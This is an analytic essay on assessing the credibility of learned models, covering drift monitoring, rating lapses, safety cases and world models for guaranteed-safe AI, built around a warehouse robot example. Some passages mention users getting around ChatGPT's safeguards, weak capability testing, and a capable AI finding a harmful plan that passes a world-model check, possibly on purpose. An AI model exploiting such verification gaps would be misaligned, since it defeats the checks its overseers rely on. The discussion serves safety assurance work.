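The learned model in their worked example, which predicts the strain in a thigh bone during a fall, passed by a small margin. Its largest permitted error is 1,300 microstrain, and its largest error in testing was 1,282. If retraining increased that error by 2%, the model would fail, even though its average error of 194 microstrain might not change.

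Aviation has been more cautious. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers models that finish learning before approval and excludes systems that keep learning in operation. This keeps the model in service identical to the approved one, but operating conditions can still change, so an operator needs a way to detect when they do.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift monitoring means checking a model in use for signs that its old test results no longer apply. A team can monitor the inputs, the predictions or the errors. For the inputs, it compares recent data with a sample from training, using the two-sample tests described earlier, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a set threshold. Monitoring the predictions works the same way. If a model that usually marks 5% of patients as high-risk starts marking 12%, either the model or the patients may have changed.

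Errors are the most direct evidence, but they take longer to interpret. Suppose a model is normally wrong 5% of the time and the team checks 400 predictions a week. The team expects 20 errors, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, and sets the alarm at 34, roughly three standard deviations higher. False alarms will be rare, but if the true error rate rises to 7%, the alarm will go off in only about one week in seven, so the team will wait about seven weeks on average. A lower threshold would shorten the wait but produce more false alarms.

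This assumes that the true outcomes arrive promptly. The warehouse company learns where its robots went two seconds after each prediction. A hospital that predicts hip fractures may wait years, and its error monitor would then measure how the model performed years ago. Sometimes the outcome never arrives because people acted on the prediction. If doctors treat a high-risk patient and she doesn't break her hip, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or the treatment worked. A company that decides against buying 20 robots never finds out how much they would have shipped.

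Without outcomes, the team can check only the inputs and predictions, which can look normal while the model fails. This happened with the air-quality sensor described earlier, whose winter inputs gave little sign of trouble. The only remedy is to measure some true values, for example by putting a reference instrument next to the sensor for a week every few months.

### When a rating should lapse

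Five rules would cover the cases in the table:

1. New weights end the old rating. Validation, explainability and uncertainty quantification go back to level 0 until the team has repeated the tests, with pass marks set before training. Records and software tests keep their levels where they still apply.
2. The team counts regressions against the last fully rated version and sets a separate limit for each dangerous condition.
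3. After a pipeline change, the rating stands only if the old and new pipelines, run side by side on the same raw inputs, lead to the same predictions within a tolerance set in advance.
4. Every rating has an end date, even if nothing appears to change. The date should come sooner where the world changes quickly, and also where outcomes arrive too late for monitoring to help.
5. A drift alarm suspends the rating for the conditions it concerns until new outcomes show that the model still works there.

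MLTRL applies a blunter version of the first rule when it moves a changed component back down its scale.

These rules are hard to apply to a world model that learns continuously. If the warehouse network updates its weights every night from the day's logs, its rating lapses every night under the first rule. The company can automate part of the retesting by running 10,000 held-out cases before each morning's shift, as long as it never trains the network on them. It can't automate the most valuable test, the week-long trial with rented robots, and the network would have changed seven times by the end of that week.

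The second rule matters most here because small changes add up. Suppose that each night 10 of the 10,000 test cases go from right to wrong and 10 others go from wrong to right. Accuracy stays at 96%, and each night's results differ little from the previous night's. After 40 nights, all 400 errors could be ones that the rated version didn't make. US device law has a similar safeguard for a different purpose. When a manufacturer claims that a new device is equivalent to one with a change control plan, it has to compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

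Continuous learning isn't necessarily a mistake. A frozen network would go out of date when the company rearranged its shelves, and the fourth and fifth rules would then end its rating too. A reasonable compromise is to let one copy learn every night while the planners use a frozen copy, and to release and rate a new frozen copy every three months. The planners' copy would be up to three months behind, plus the time the rating takes, but the results of the trial with the rented robots would apply to the network they were using. If the warehouse changed so fast that a three-month-old network was useless, the company could still use the nightly version for routine traffic, where errors show up within seconds, but it shouldn't rely on that version to decide whether to buy 20 robots.

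## Should credibility be scored in grades or argued in a safety case?

A credibility profile records how far a team has got with each kind of evidence, but not why that evidence is enough for a particular decision. Engineers make that case in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports that standards and regulations require safety cases for cars, rail signalling, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas. It makes sense to use both for high-stakes decisions, because each exposes weaknesses that the other hides.

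### The parts of a safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through a hypothetical case for a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. One fragment of it has all the usual parts:

- Claim: if criminals use the model for a new type of cyberattack, the developer can detect this and take the model offline within seven days.
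- Argument: the claim follows from three smaller ones, about the time needed to detect the attack, revise the safety case and shut the model down. It also needs a "side-claim" that no time passes between these steps.
- Evidence: the developer has successfully tested its emergency shutdown.
- Assumption: the test resembled a real emergency.
- Counter-argument, or "defeater": staff may not follow the procedure under pressure.

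Defeaters come in three types. Suppose a company claims that its robots stop in time and cites brake tests. A robot that failed to stop in time would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence against the claim. A faulty tape measure would be an undermining defeater, because it makes the test results unreliable. If the tested robots carried no load, that would be an undercutting defeater, because accurate results for empty robots may not support a claim about loaded ones.

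Many engineers draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The best-known format is Goal Structuring Notation, which uses a different shape for each kind of part. Of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 17 had used a structured notation and 13 had written safety cases in ordinary prose.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the University of York's method for machine learning components, which has six stages. Its main example is a self-driving car that has to detect pedestrians.

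1. Scoping: safety engineers decide which of the car's safety requirements the learned component must meet. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it.
2. Requirements: the team turns this into something measurable, such as locating each person to within 5 pixels in any lighting the car will meet. Experts then check that a component meeting these requirements would keep the car safe.
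3. Data: the team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. Hawkins and colleagues give a warning example, a kidney-failure model whose training data were 93.6% male. The team also sets aside verification data, chosen to break the model, and hides them from the developers.
4. Learning: the developers train several candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and select one using internal tests.
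5. Verification: people independent of the developers check every requirement, by testing or by formal proof.
6. Deployment: engineers install the component, test the whole system in realistic scenarios and monitor the assumptions. If the team assumed daylight, the car must notice when it gets dark and hand control to the driver.

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a ready-made argument pattern, and together the patterns form a safety case for the component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence from the process.

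AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from stored, labelled examples and then stop learning, so it suits a frozen simulator better than one that updates every night. It requires teams that test in simulation to show that the simulator represents the real environment, but it doesn't explain how, and this is the guidance most needed for world models. Its verification pattern marks the claim that the test environment is representative as "not developed further". A credibility assessment of the simulator could supply evidence for that claim.

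### How the methods treat doubts

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case and lists topics and pitfalls that the case should address. Nine of the 19 practitioners used checklists, often based on standards such as UL 4600, and mostly to look for gaps rather than to prove compliance. A checklist can help a team find doubts that other engineers have already had, but not doubts specific to the team's own argument.

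Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes looking for such doubts part of building a safety case. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), reports that conventional safety cases were not working well for autonomous systems based on machine learning. It asks teams to look for defeaters and to build "countercases" against their own claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that safety engineers have always questioned their arguments but have often not written the questions down.

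As Barrett and colleagues describe it, a team using Assurance 2.0 first builds the argument in favour of safety, then looks for reasons it might be wrong, called defeaters, and finally lists the doubts that remain. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it challenges and every claim above it in the tree count as unsupported. Someone then has to assess and accept the risk from the remaining doubts. Barrett and colleagues couldn't find a method for that assessment in Assurance 2.0, and they think it will be especially hard for frontier AI, where some of the hazards are unknown.

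The method also distinguishes strong evidence from a claim that people already believed. One measure of the weight that evidence *E* gives a claim *C* is

log(P(*C* | *E*)/P(*C*))

A test that raises an assessor's belief from 90% to 95% scores only 0.05 on the measure (using natural logarithms), although the final belief is high. A rise from 30% to 90% scores 1.10. A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising if the claim were false. After 60 brake tests on a dry floor, ten on a wet floor would probably add more than another 60 on the dry one.

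### One speed limit, presented twice

Suppose the warehouse company from the earlier example wants to set a speed limit for robots in aisles where people walk. It trains a second network on logs of past stops to predict how far a robot travels after its scanner detects a person. The company proposes a limit of 2.5 metres per second, and robots must stop within 2.5 metres. The figures are invented.

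The company has written its own level descriptions for the elements in Sandia's table that lack public ones. Its credibility profile looks like this:

| Element | Reached | Required | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data representation | 2 | 2 | The logs match the speeds, loads and floors in use, including combinations |
| Domain awareness | 1 | 1 | Predicted distances rise with speed and load, as they should |
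| Code and solution evaluation | 0 | 2 | The company trained the network only once |
| Explainability | 1 | 1 | Engineers have looked at a few explanations |
| Validation | 2 | 2 | The company compared predictions with 60 new stops at up to 3 metres per second |
| Uncertainty quantification | 1 | 2 | The company checked the network's intervals only on randomly chosen logs |

The same company could argue for the limit as follows:

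- Claim: the simulator is accurate enough to set a limit of 2.5 metres per second.
- Evidence: at that speed, the longest simulated stop is 2.3 metres.
- Evidence: in 60 real stops, the simulator never underestimated the distance by more than 0.15 metres, a tolerance the company had set beforehand.
- Side-claim: the 60 stops are typical of those the robots will make in service.
- Assumption: the scanner detects people at least 2.5 metres away.
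- Argument: a real stop should therefore take at most 2.3 + 0.15 = 2.45 metres, which is within the limit.

The argument includes the reason an error of 0.15 metres is acceptable, and the profile doesn't. If the company wanted a speed limit of 2.6 metres per second instead, the longest simulated stop might be 2.47 metres, and adding the same error would give 2.62 metres, which is too far. The profile would be the same for both limits, because the company would have done the same work.

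The side-claim also gives a reviewer something specific to attack. Suppose she discovers that all 60 test robots had new brakes. A robot with speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a* needs roughly

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With *t* = 0.3 seconds and *a* = 2 metres per second squared, a robot at the speed limit stops in 2.31 metres. If worn brakes reduce *a* to 1.5, it needs 2.83 metres. Nobody recorded brake wear in the logs, so the comparison behind the data score could not have revealed the problem. She might also object that 60 successes show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 5% of stops exceed the tolerance, which could still mean many bad stops a day in a busy warehouse.

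But the argument leaves out the fact that the company trained the network only once. Every statement could be true, and a reader could agree with each step without wondering what the network would have predicted if trained with another random seed. In the profile, the 0 for code and solution evaluation is hard to miss. Profiles also make it easy to compare simulators from two suppliers row by row, whereas two safety cases may divide the problem so differently that none of their parts match. Kaizer's axioms would make safety cases easier to compare by fixing the claims in advance.

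### Do safety cases improve judgement?

Most of the evidence that safety cases improve judgement comes from interviews and questionnaires with practitioners, because real safety cases often contain confidential information and researchers rarely get to study complete ones. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and 17 said that assessing confidence in a safety case had helped their projects. But the participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and 14 had written safety cases themselves, so they may have been inclined to think well of them. Only six said they had used such an assessment to support a decision to deploy a system.

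The practitioners' experience favours safety cases with defeaters over those without. Twelve had used defeaters. One of them had produced a safety case for each of several product releases before trying defeaters, and then found about 25 problems that the earlier cases had missed, about a dozen of which were hard to fix. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that an ordinary safety case can leave its authors overconfident.

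Confirmation bias is the most likely reason. People who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe, and Diemert and colleagues note that the resulting bias has contributed to severe accidents. The risk is clear in an inability argument, which holds that an AI model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill. The evidence is usually that the model failed test tasks. As Barrett and colleagues point out, a developer who expects the model to fail may choose unusually hard tasks, and failures on those are weak evidence about easier attacks. The developer may also use test methods too weak to bring out the model's full ability. Once a model has the skill, an inability argument no longer works, and the developer has to argue instead that controls prevent harm or that the model can be trusted.

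Barrett and colleagues recommend assigning people to attack the safety case, first inside the company and then outside it. They report that outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch, and that one person involved credited the reviewers' different mindset. However, practitioners complained that the search for defeaters (reasons the case might be wrong) has no stopping rule, and that a team can make a case look stronger by rewording ordinary claims as defeaters and then "resolving" them.

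Methods that express confidence as a number have a worse record. Thirteen of the 19 practitioners had a negative opinion of them, one had a positive opinion, and only two had used such a method on a real system. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Diemert and colleagues also describe a study in which Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples for several published methods, and mostly failed or got implausible results.

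Simple arithmetic explains part of the difficulty. If a claim needs *n* independent parts to be true, the confidence in it is the product

P(*C*) = P(*S*₁) × P(*S*₂) × … × P(*S_n*)

The fragment about taking a model offline has seven parts. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the whole fragment is only 48%. To reach 95%, Barrett and colleagues needed about 99.3% in every part. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial safety case with around 500 elements. If 500 independent claims all had to be true, reaching 95% would require about 99.99% confidence in each. Nobody can judge a claim such as "staff will follow the procedure" that precisely. Separate lines of argument for the same claim would help, since two independent ones at 90% each would leave only a 1% chance that both fail.

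Bloomfield and Rushby advise using their numbers only for comparisons, such as finding the weakest part of an argument. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats their view that no single measurement can capture confidence. The objection to averaging PCMM's six scores is similar. Barrett and colleagues also tried having language models act as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate.

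A better test of safety cases would be to take systems with known faults, give some reviewers a safety case, others a profile and others the raw evidence, and count how many faults each group found.

### Credible parts in an unreliable whole

Most decisions depend on several models joined together. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* argues that credible components don't guarantee a credible whole, because errors that are acceptable in each model can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose the warehouse company also has a model of the scanner, which predicts that robots detect people 3 metres away. The scanner team validated it to within 0.6 metres, which was good enough for planning where to put the shelves. A robot could then detect someone at 2.4 metres, take 2.45 metres to stop, and hit the person, even though both models were within their tolerances.

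Joining models can also push one of them outside the conditions in which its team tested it. If the scanner team tested only robots moving at up to 2 metres per second, its validation doesn't cover the proposed limit. MLTRL's lowest-part rule wouldn't reveal either problem, because each model could have a high level. In a safety case, the conflict can at least appear in the assumption about the scanner, but someone has to check that assumption against the scanner team's figures. AMLAS leaves this check to the safety case for the whole system.

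The paper suggests measuring how much each component affects the result that the decision depends on. A common method is to change one parameter at a time, which takes only 21 runs for a simulation with 20 parameters. But the results hold only near the starting values and could miss a threshold, such as the speed at which wheels begin to skid. The method also measures the influence of single parameters rather than whole models, which may have dozens of them. A whole model can't be removed to test its influence, because the models that use its output would have no input, so the paper proposes replacing it with a cruder version. The company could swap its network for the stopping formula above and see whether the speed limit changes. If it hardly does, the network's finer details don't matter much for this decision. The paper presents this as an idea for development and concludes that no complete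 method yet exists for judging a combination of models.

### Grades for the amount of evidence, an argument for the decision

In the combined form, the company would first set a required level for each element, based on the harm a wrong speed limit could do. It would then write the argument, citing the evidence for each element or explaining why the claim doesn't need it. Finally, outside reviewers would look for defeaters, and any they upheld would block the decision even if every element met its required level.

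For the speed limit, the grades would require the company to retrain its network with other seeds and to check the network's uncertainty intervals on robots whose data it had kept entirely out of training. Answering the reviewers' defeater would require it to test worn brakes. Neither the grades nor the safety case alone would have led to all three tests.

Parts of this approach are already in use. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software require more rigorous safety work when the risk is higher. A questionnaire from the French research institute IRT SystemX sets minimum scores for a simulation according to how critical it is, and also takes into account whether engineers will connect it to other models. AMLAS includes a small element of grading, as it calls for more independence between developers and verifiers when a component is more critical. For frontier AI, Barrett and colleagues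 know of no standard that defines how much assurance is enough, so each developer sets its own requirement.

This freedom creates the main danger of combining the two forms, because a team that falls short on one element can usually write a plausible paragraph about why it doesn't matter. The project should therefore fix the required levels before it sees any results, and let only an independent reviewer approve an exception. The opposite mistake is to treat the required levels as the argument, since the warehouse company could raise every score to its required level and still have tested only new brakes.

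The other objection is that the combined form takes more work, because it adds grading to building and attacking an argument. Thirteen of the 19 practitioners named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence. The extra work is reasonable for a robot that could injure someone, but a short profile is enough if the company only wants to know which of two shelf layouts to study first.

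## Could a credibility profile certify the world model in guaranteed-safe AI?

A credibility profile alone could not certify the world model in guaranteed-safe AI, because the safety guarantee depends on how often the model is wrong, and the profile's levels don't measure that. People could still use a profile to reject a poor model before starting work on a proof.

### Three parts and a proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use the term "guaranteed-safe AI" for a family of proposals that would give AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. They doubt that testing alone can justify high confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI, for example, evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They use bridges to illustrate what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed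 within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

The proposals have three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and supplies a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

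Suppose the warehouse company from the earlier example wants an AI controller to choose every robot's route and speed. The specification is that no robot hits a person in a million time steps. The world model predicts how robots and people move. The verifier computes or bounds *ψ*(*π*, *m*), the probability that nobody gets hit under controller *π* and world model *m*. It might prove that *ψ*(*π*, *m*) = 1.

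That formula does not include the real warehouse. If *m* leaves out worn brakes, a robot can still hit someone even when the proof is flawless. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as showing that a system meets its specification, and validation as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. By these definitions, this controller would pass verification but fail validation.

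Dalrymple and colleagues let a world model return a set of probability distributions for each state and action, so that it can handle Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability. For example, the company can't say how likely a worker is to step into an aisle. Its model could instead allow workers to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and the verifier would have to show that the controller is safe however they move within that limit. A wider set of possibilities protects against more mistakes but makes the proof harder. If the model allowed workers to appear anywhere at any moment, the only provably safe controller would keep the robots parked.

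### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | World model | Ways to build it that they discuss | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design | None | Any assumption, including ones nobody has noticed |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | None | Any prediction, especially in new conditions |
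| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature | Approximate Bayesian learning; language models that write programs | The true explanation may be missing from the candidates |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Language models that write programs, followed by an audit | The experts may share a mistake, or a measured value may be off |
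| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Manual engineering; derivation from physics | The starting conditions |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | Manual engineering | The real system may differ from the one in the proof |

A probabilistic causal model gives the possible results of each action and their probabilities. A sound abstraction leaves out detail but allows every behaviour that the full physics allows, so a proof that nothing bad happens in the abstraction also holds for the full physics.

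Dalrymple and colleagues divide the levels into those that qualify as guaranteed-safe AI, those that may qualify and those that fail. Their definition requires an explicit world model, which excludes level 0, where assumptions are unstated. Every construction method they discuss aims for level 2 or higher. The video simulators and driving models described earlier would be at level 1. They warn that many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, and they want world models that people can trust, ideally because people understand them. One system can mix levels, with a stronger model for its sensors than for the people around it.

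These levels mostly grade the kind of model, while most of a credibility profile grades the evidence about the model. They resemble PCMM's physics element, which also grades the kind of model, since it puts anything fully empirical at level 0, but they lack PCMM's other five elements. The levels overlap somewhat with the grading of evidence, because the expert audit at level 3 is a form of peer review.

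A model at a higher level can still make worse predictions. The stopping formula from the speed-limit example is a causal model that an engineer can audit in a minute, and it could reach level 3 with probability distributions for its inputs. But if the company had measured braking only on new brakes, the formula would underestimate the stopping distance of a robot with worn brakes by about half a metre. A level 1 network trained on data from robots of all ages might do better. Moving to level 4 wouldn't help, because the laws of physics don't determine how worn a particular brake is. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with poisons, because a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law.

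The kind of model still matters, because it affects how far evidence from one condition applies to others. A brake test at 2 metres per second supports the formula's prediction at 2.5 metres per second, but gives much less support to a network's prediction at that speed.

### What a million steps require

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the worry about wrong world models partly with a short calculation in a footnote. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and someone has proved that a policy meets its specification for *n* steps according to the model. Then the policy meets it in the real world with probability at least

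(1 − *ε*)^*n*

If a world model has an error rate of one in a million per step, a safety proof that relies on it guarantees only a (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37 chance of safety over a million steps. The real chance may be much higher, because the formula treats every model error as an accident and most errors are harmless.

The company can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below *ε* if the model makes no error in about 3/*ε* independent trials, because that is the number of trials *N* at which (1 − *ε*)^*N* falls to 0.05.

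| Error rate per step, *ε* | Guaranteed chance of safety over a million steps | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 37% | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 90.5% | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99% | 300 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% | 3 billion |

The warehouse model advances two seconds per step, so a million steps is 23 days of operation and 3 billion is 190 years. A single error during the trials would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion steps. These figures are underestimates, because neighbouring steps resemble each other and don't count as independent trials.

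The formula also requires that the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors, be at most *ε*. If *ε* bounds only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee weakens to 1 − *nε*, which is still 99.9% for *ε* = 10⁻⁹ but zero for *ε* = 10⁻⁶.

A credibility profile doesn't supply *ε*. Suppose the company's intervals have earned level 3 for uncertainty quantification because independent reviewers checked them on 299 fresh cases and found no misses. This shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. At a 1% error rate, the guarantee is 99% for one step and 37% for a hundred steps. Another company might earn the same level with 10,000 cases, and the level would not show the difference. Conformal prediction gives an error rate, but it would need almost a billion calibration cases to reach one miss in a billion.

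The company could also test the controller directly, without a world model. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of million-step runs end in an accident, it would need about 3,000 accident-free runs, which is again 3 billion steps. So if trials are the only evidence about the world model, the proof saves no work for a single controller. It saves work only if the company can reuse the validated model for other controllers, or if it knows something about the world that makes most of the trials unnecessary, such as a physical law or a safe upper limit on walking speed. This seems to me the best reason to want a world model above level 1.

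Dalrymple and colleagues suggest one easier way to reach a useful guarantee, which is to deploy a system for a limited time and then verify it again. For a 99.9% guarantee over ten steps, an error rate of 10⁻⁴ per step is enough, and 30,000 trials could show it. But a year contains about 1.6 million periods of ten steps. If each had a 0.1% chance of an accident, the company should expect about 1,600 accidents a year. Short periods reduce the total risk only if something catches the model's errors before they do harm.

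They also recommend a monitor that checks whether the world still matches the model, and a trustworthy backup controller that takes over if it doesn't. If these stopped 999 out of 1,000 model errors from causing an accident, the model's own error rate could be 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁹. Three million steps, or 69 days, would be enough to show that. The company would also have to test the monitor and the backup on about 3,000 model errors, staged if necessary, without a failure. A company could carry out this programme, but the calculation holds only if the staged errors are as hard to catch as real ones.

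### Planners look for the model's mistakes

The error rate in the formula has to hold wherever the chosen controller takes the system. An average over ordinary operation isn't enough, because a planner searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome rather than an ordinary one. A plan can look good either because it is good or because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose a planner compares 10 million schedules for the warehouse, and the world model is wrong about only ten of them. In those ten, it wrongly predicts that two robots can pass each other at a narrow crossing, so the schedules look faster than any that would work. The planner picks the schedule with the fastest predicted time, so it always chooses one of those ten, even though the model is right about 99.9999% of the schedules. The verifier won't catch the error because it uses the same model.

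Random errors cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose all the schedules are equally good, and the model's forecast for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 orders an hour. The best-looking of 1,000 schedules will seem about 32 orders an hour better than it is. With a million schedules the figure is about 49, because the largest error tends to grow with the number of schedules searched, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

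Likewise, a planner that used one of the video models described earlier to choose a robot's grasps would favour grasps that the model wrongly shows succeeding but that would fail in reality.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar danger for specifications. A measurable stand-in for "harm" may agree with people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for the stand-in. The same reasoning applies to the world model, and a capable AI system makes the problem worse. If the system has information about the real world that the world model lacks, it could find a harmful plan that passes a check against the model, by accident or on purpose.

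The right measure is therefore the largest error over all the plans the planner might choose. Like the worst-case accuracy in the In Silico World consensus, it cannot be measured directly.

One remedy is to retest the model on the plan the search selects. This gives an unbiased error rate for that plan, but the company has to repeat the trials whenever the planner produces a new one. That weakens one of the advantages Dalrymple and colleagues claim for their approach, which is that most of the work is done once and later systems take little effort to verify. The other remedy is to use a model that returns a wide enough set of outcomes everywhere. If the model allowed for a collision at every narrow crossing, none of the ten false schedules would pass, but some workable ones would fail too.

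### What a profile could contribute

A profile is useful here mainly because it can show that a model isn't ready. Any assessment starts from a context of use, so the company would have to state the speeds, loads, floor conditions and fleet sizes the model covers. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a world model to include its domain of applicability. If the controller's proof covers 60 robots and the validation covers 40, an assessor can see the mismatch without checking the proof.

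A proof, like a safety case, can hide missing evidence. A score of 0 for code and solution evaluation shows that the company trained *m* only once, whereas a proof that *ψ*(*π*, *m*) = 1 does not.

The company could set required profile levels before training the model and let the verifier's work begin only after the model reaches them. Formal proofs take a lot of skilled work, so rejecting a bad model early saves money and reduces risk. The ladder of admissibility levels for driving simulators, described earlier, could be used in the same way.

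A gap in the profile can also change the proof. If the data contain no wet floors, the company can widen the model there, so that a robot on a wet floor may take any distance up to some safe limit to stop. The verifier then has to look for a controller that stays safe despite the missing data, and it may not find one. I think this would be the most valuable use of a profile in guaranteed-safe AI, because a low score would lead to a more cautious guarantee instead of a written caveat.

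The objection is that a profile only documents effort, as PCMM's developers largely conceded, and none of the trials described earlier tested whether models with higher ratings predict more accurately. Ratings may well correlate with accuracy, since a team that looks for errors will usually fix some of them, but nobody has shown how strong the correlation is.

Researchers could rate the credibility of 50 world models and measure each one's error rate on fresh trials. Suppose they found that models at level 3 were wrong less than once in 10,000 steps. That would be a real advance, and with a good monitor it might be enough for some uses. But it could not show that level 3 models are wrong only once in a billion steps, because checking even one model at that rate takes billions of trials, which is the kind of testing the ratings were supposed to replace.

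If approval depended on the profile, teams would also have a reason to optimize for its levels. A team that needs a 2 for validation may choose 60 easy test stops over 60 informative ones. Having independent reviewers pick the tests can limit this but can't remove the incentive. A profile should therefore be used to reject world models, not to approve them.

### Does every safety method have this problem?

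Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that every AI safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

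The comparison with testing is fair. They give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without a failure, which gives 63% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a million miles. Reaching 95% confidence would take 3 million miles without a failure. That inference assumes the future will resemble the test, and it could fail if other drivers became more aggressive once they were used to automated cars. An explicit model would at least include an assumption about other drivers that a regulator could challenge.

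But an assumption can be written down and still be false, and a proof may lead people to trust it more than they should. The road tests also had the advantage of real drivers, who might do something that nobody had thought to include in a model.

They also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I find this less convincing. A dangerous system needs to be right only about the plan it chooses, but a safety guarantee requires a model that is right about every plan the system might choose. And even if an AI system contains an accurate model, people need evidence of its accuracy before they can rely on it.

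Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is a detailed criticism that starts from the point that proofs concern symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's software had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but the proof did not cover the landing. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

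He also thinks the most worrying threats are too complex to model. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single cell that had been simplified for the purpose covered 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting conditions is also difficult. A project to map one-millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection to proofs about DNA, which he says would need something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

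Dickson is partly attacking a stronger claim than the one in the 2024 proposal. He describes its supporters as mostly wanting proof of a zero failure rate, but the definition of guaranteed-safe AI also accepts upper bounds on the probability of harm, and in some cases estimates of those bounds. A commenter on his post objected, correctly, that nobody needs to simulate a human body to build a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. But Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of an AI system that verifies whether any given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set bound, and Dickson's criticism applies fully to that example.

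Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answered in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. An untrusted AI could supply a design with a proof, and a small trusted program could check the proof with little computation. Another commenter replied that this works for a program's own behavior but not for its effects on other systems. Proving that a program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server, for example, would require describing the bug in advance. Omohundro then said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. This narrower aim is much more achievable, since verifying a lock or a firewall requires only a small world model.

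Even a small model can be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether her machine is the one the proof describes. An assessor could help by inspecting the machine, but would have to keep inspecting it for as long as it was in use.

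### Bengio's route and the Safeguarded AI programme

Yoshua Bengio, another co-author, has proposed learning many world models at once. A neural network would estimate P(*T* | *D*), the probability of each theory *T* given the data *D*. The probability that an action causes harm is then an average over the theories:

P(harm) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) P(harm | *T*)

If a theory with 98% probability predicts no harm from a warehouse schedule, and one with 2% probability predicts a 50% chance of a collision, the weighted average chance of a collision is 1%. A company with a limit of 0.1% would reject the schedule. Averaging over theories makes errors harder for a planner to exploit, because a bad plan has to look safe under nearly every plausible theory, not just one.

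The approach works only if the true theory, or something close to it, is among the candidates and gets a reasonable probability. Exact calculation is usually intractable, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect the network's estimate to get closer to the right answer with more computing. They put the approach at level 2, or level 4 if the model passes further checks. If the estimate missed the 2% theory, the schedule would pass with a predicted risk of zero. The cyclone models trained without strong storms show how this could happen, since they all made the same mistake. In 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that estimates what is true without pursuing goals of its own.

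Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of the wider proposal. It had £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped it would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs first.

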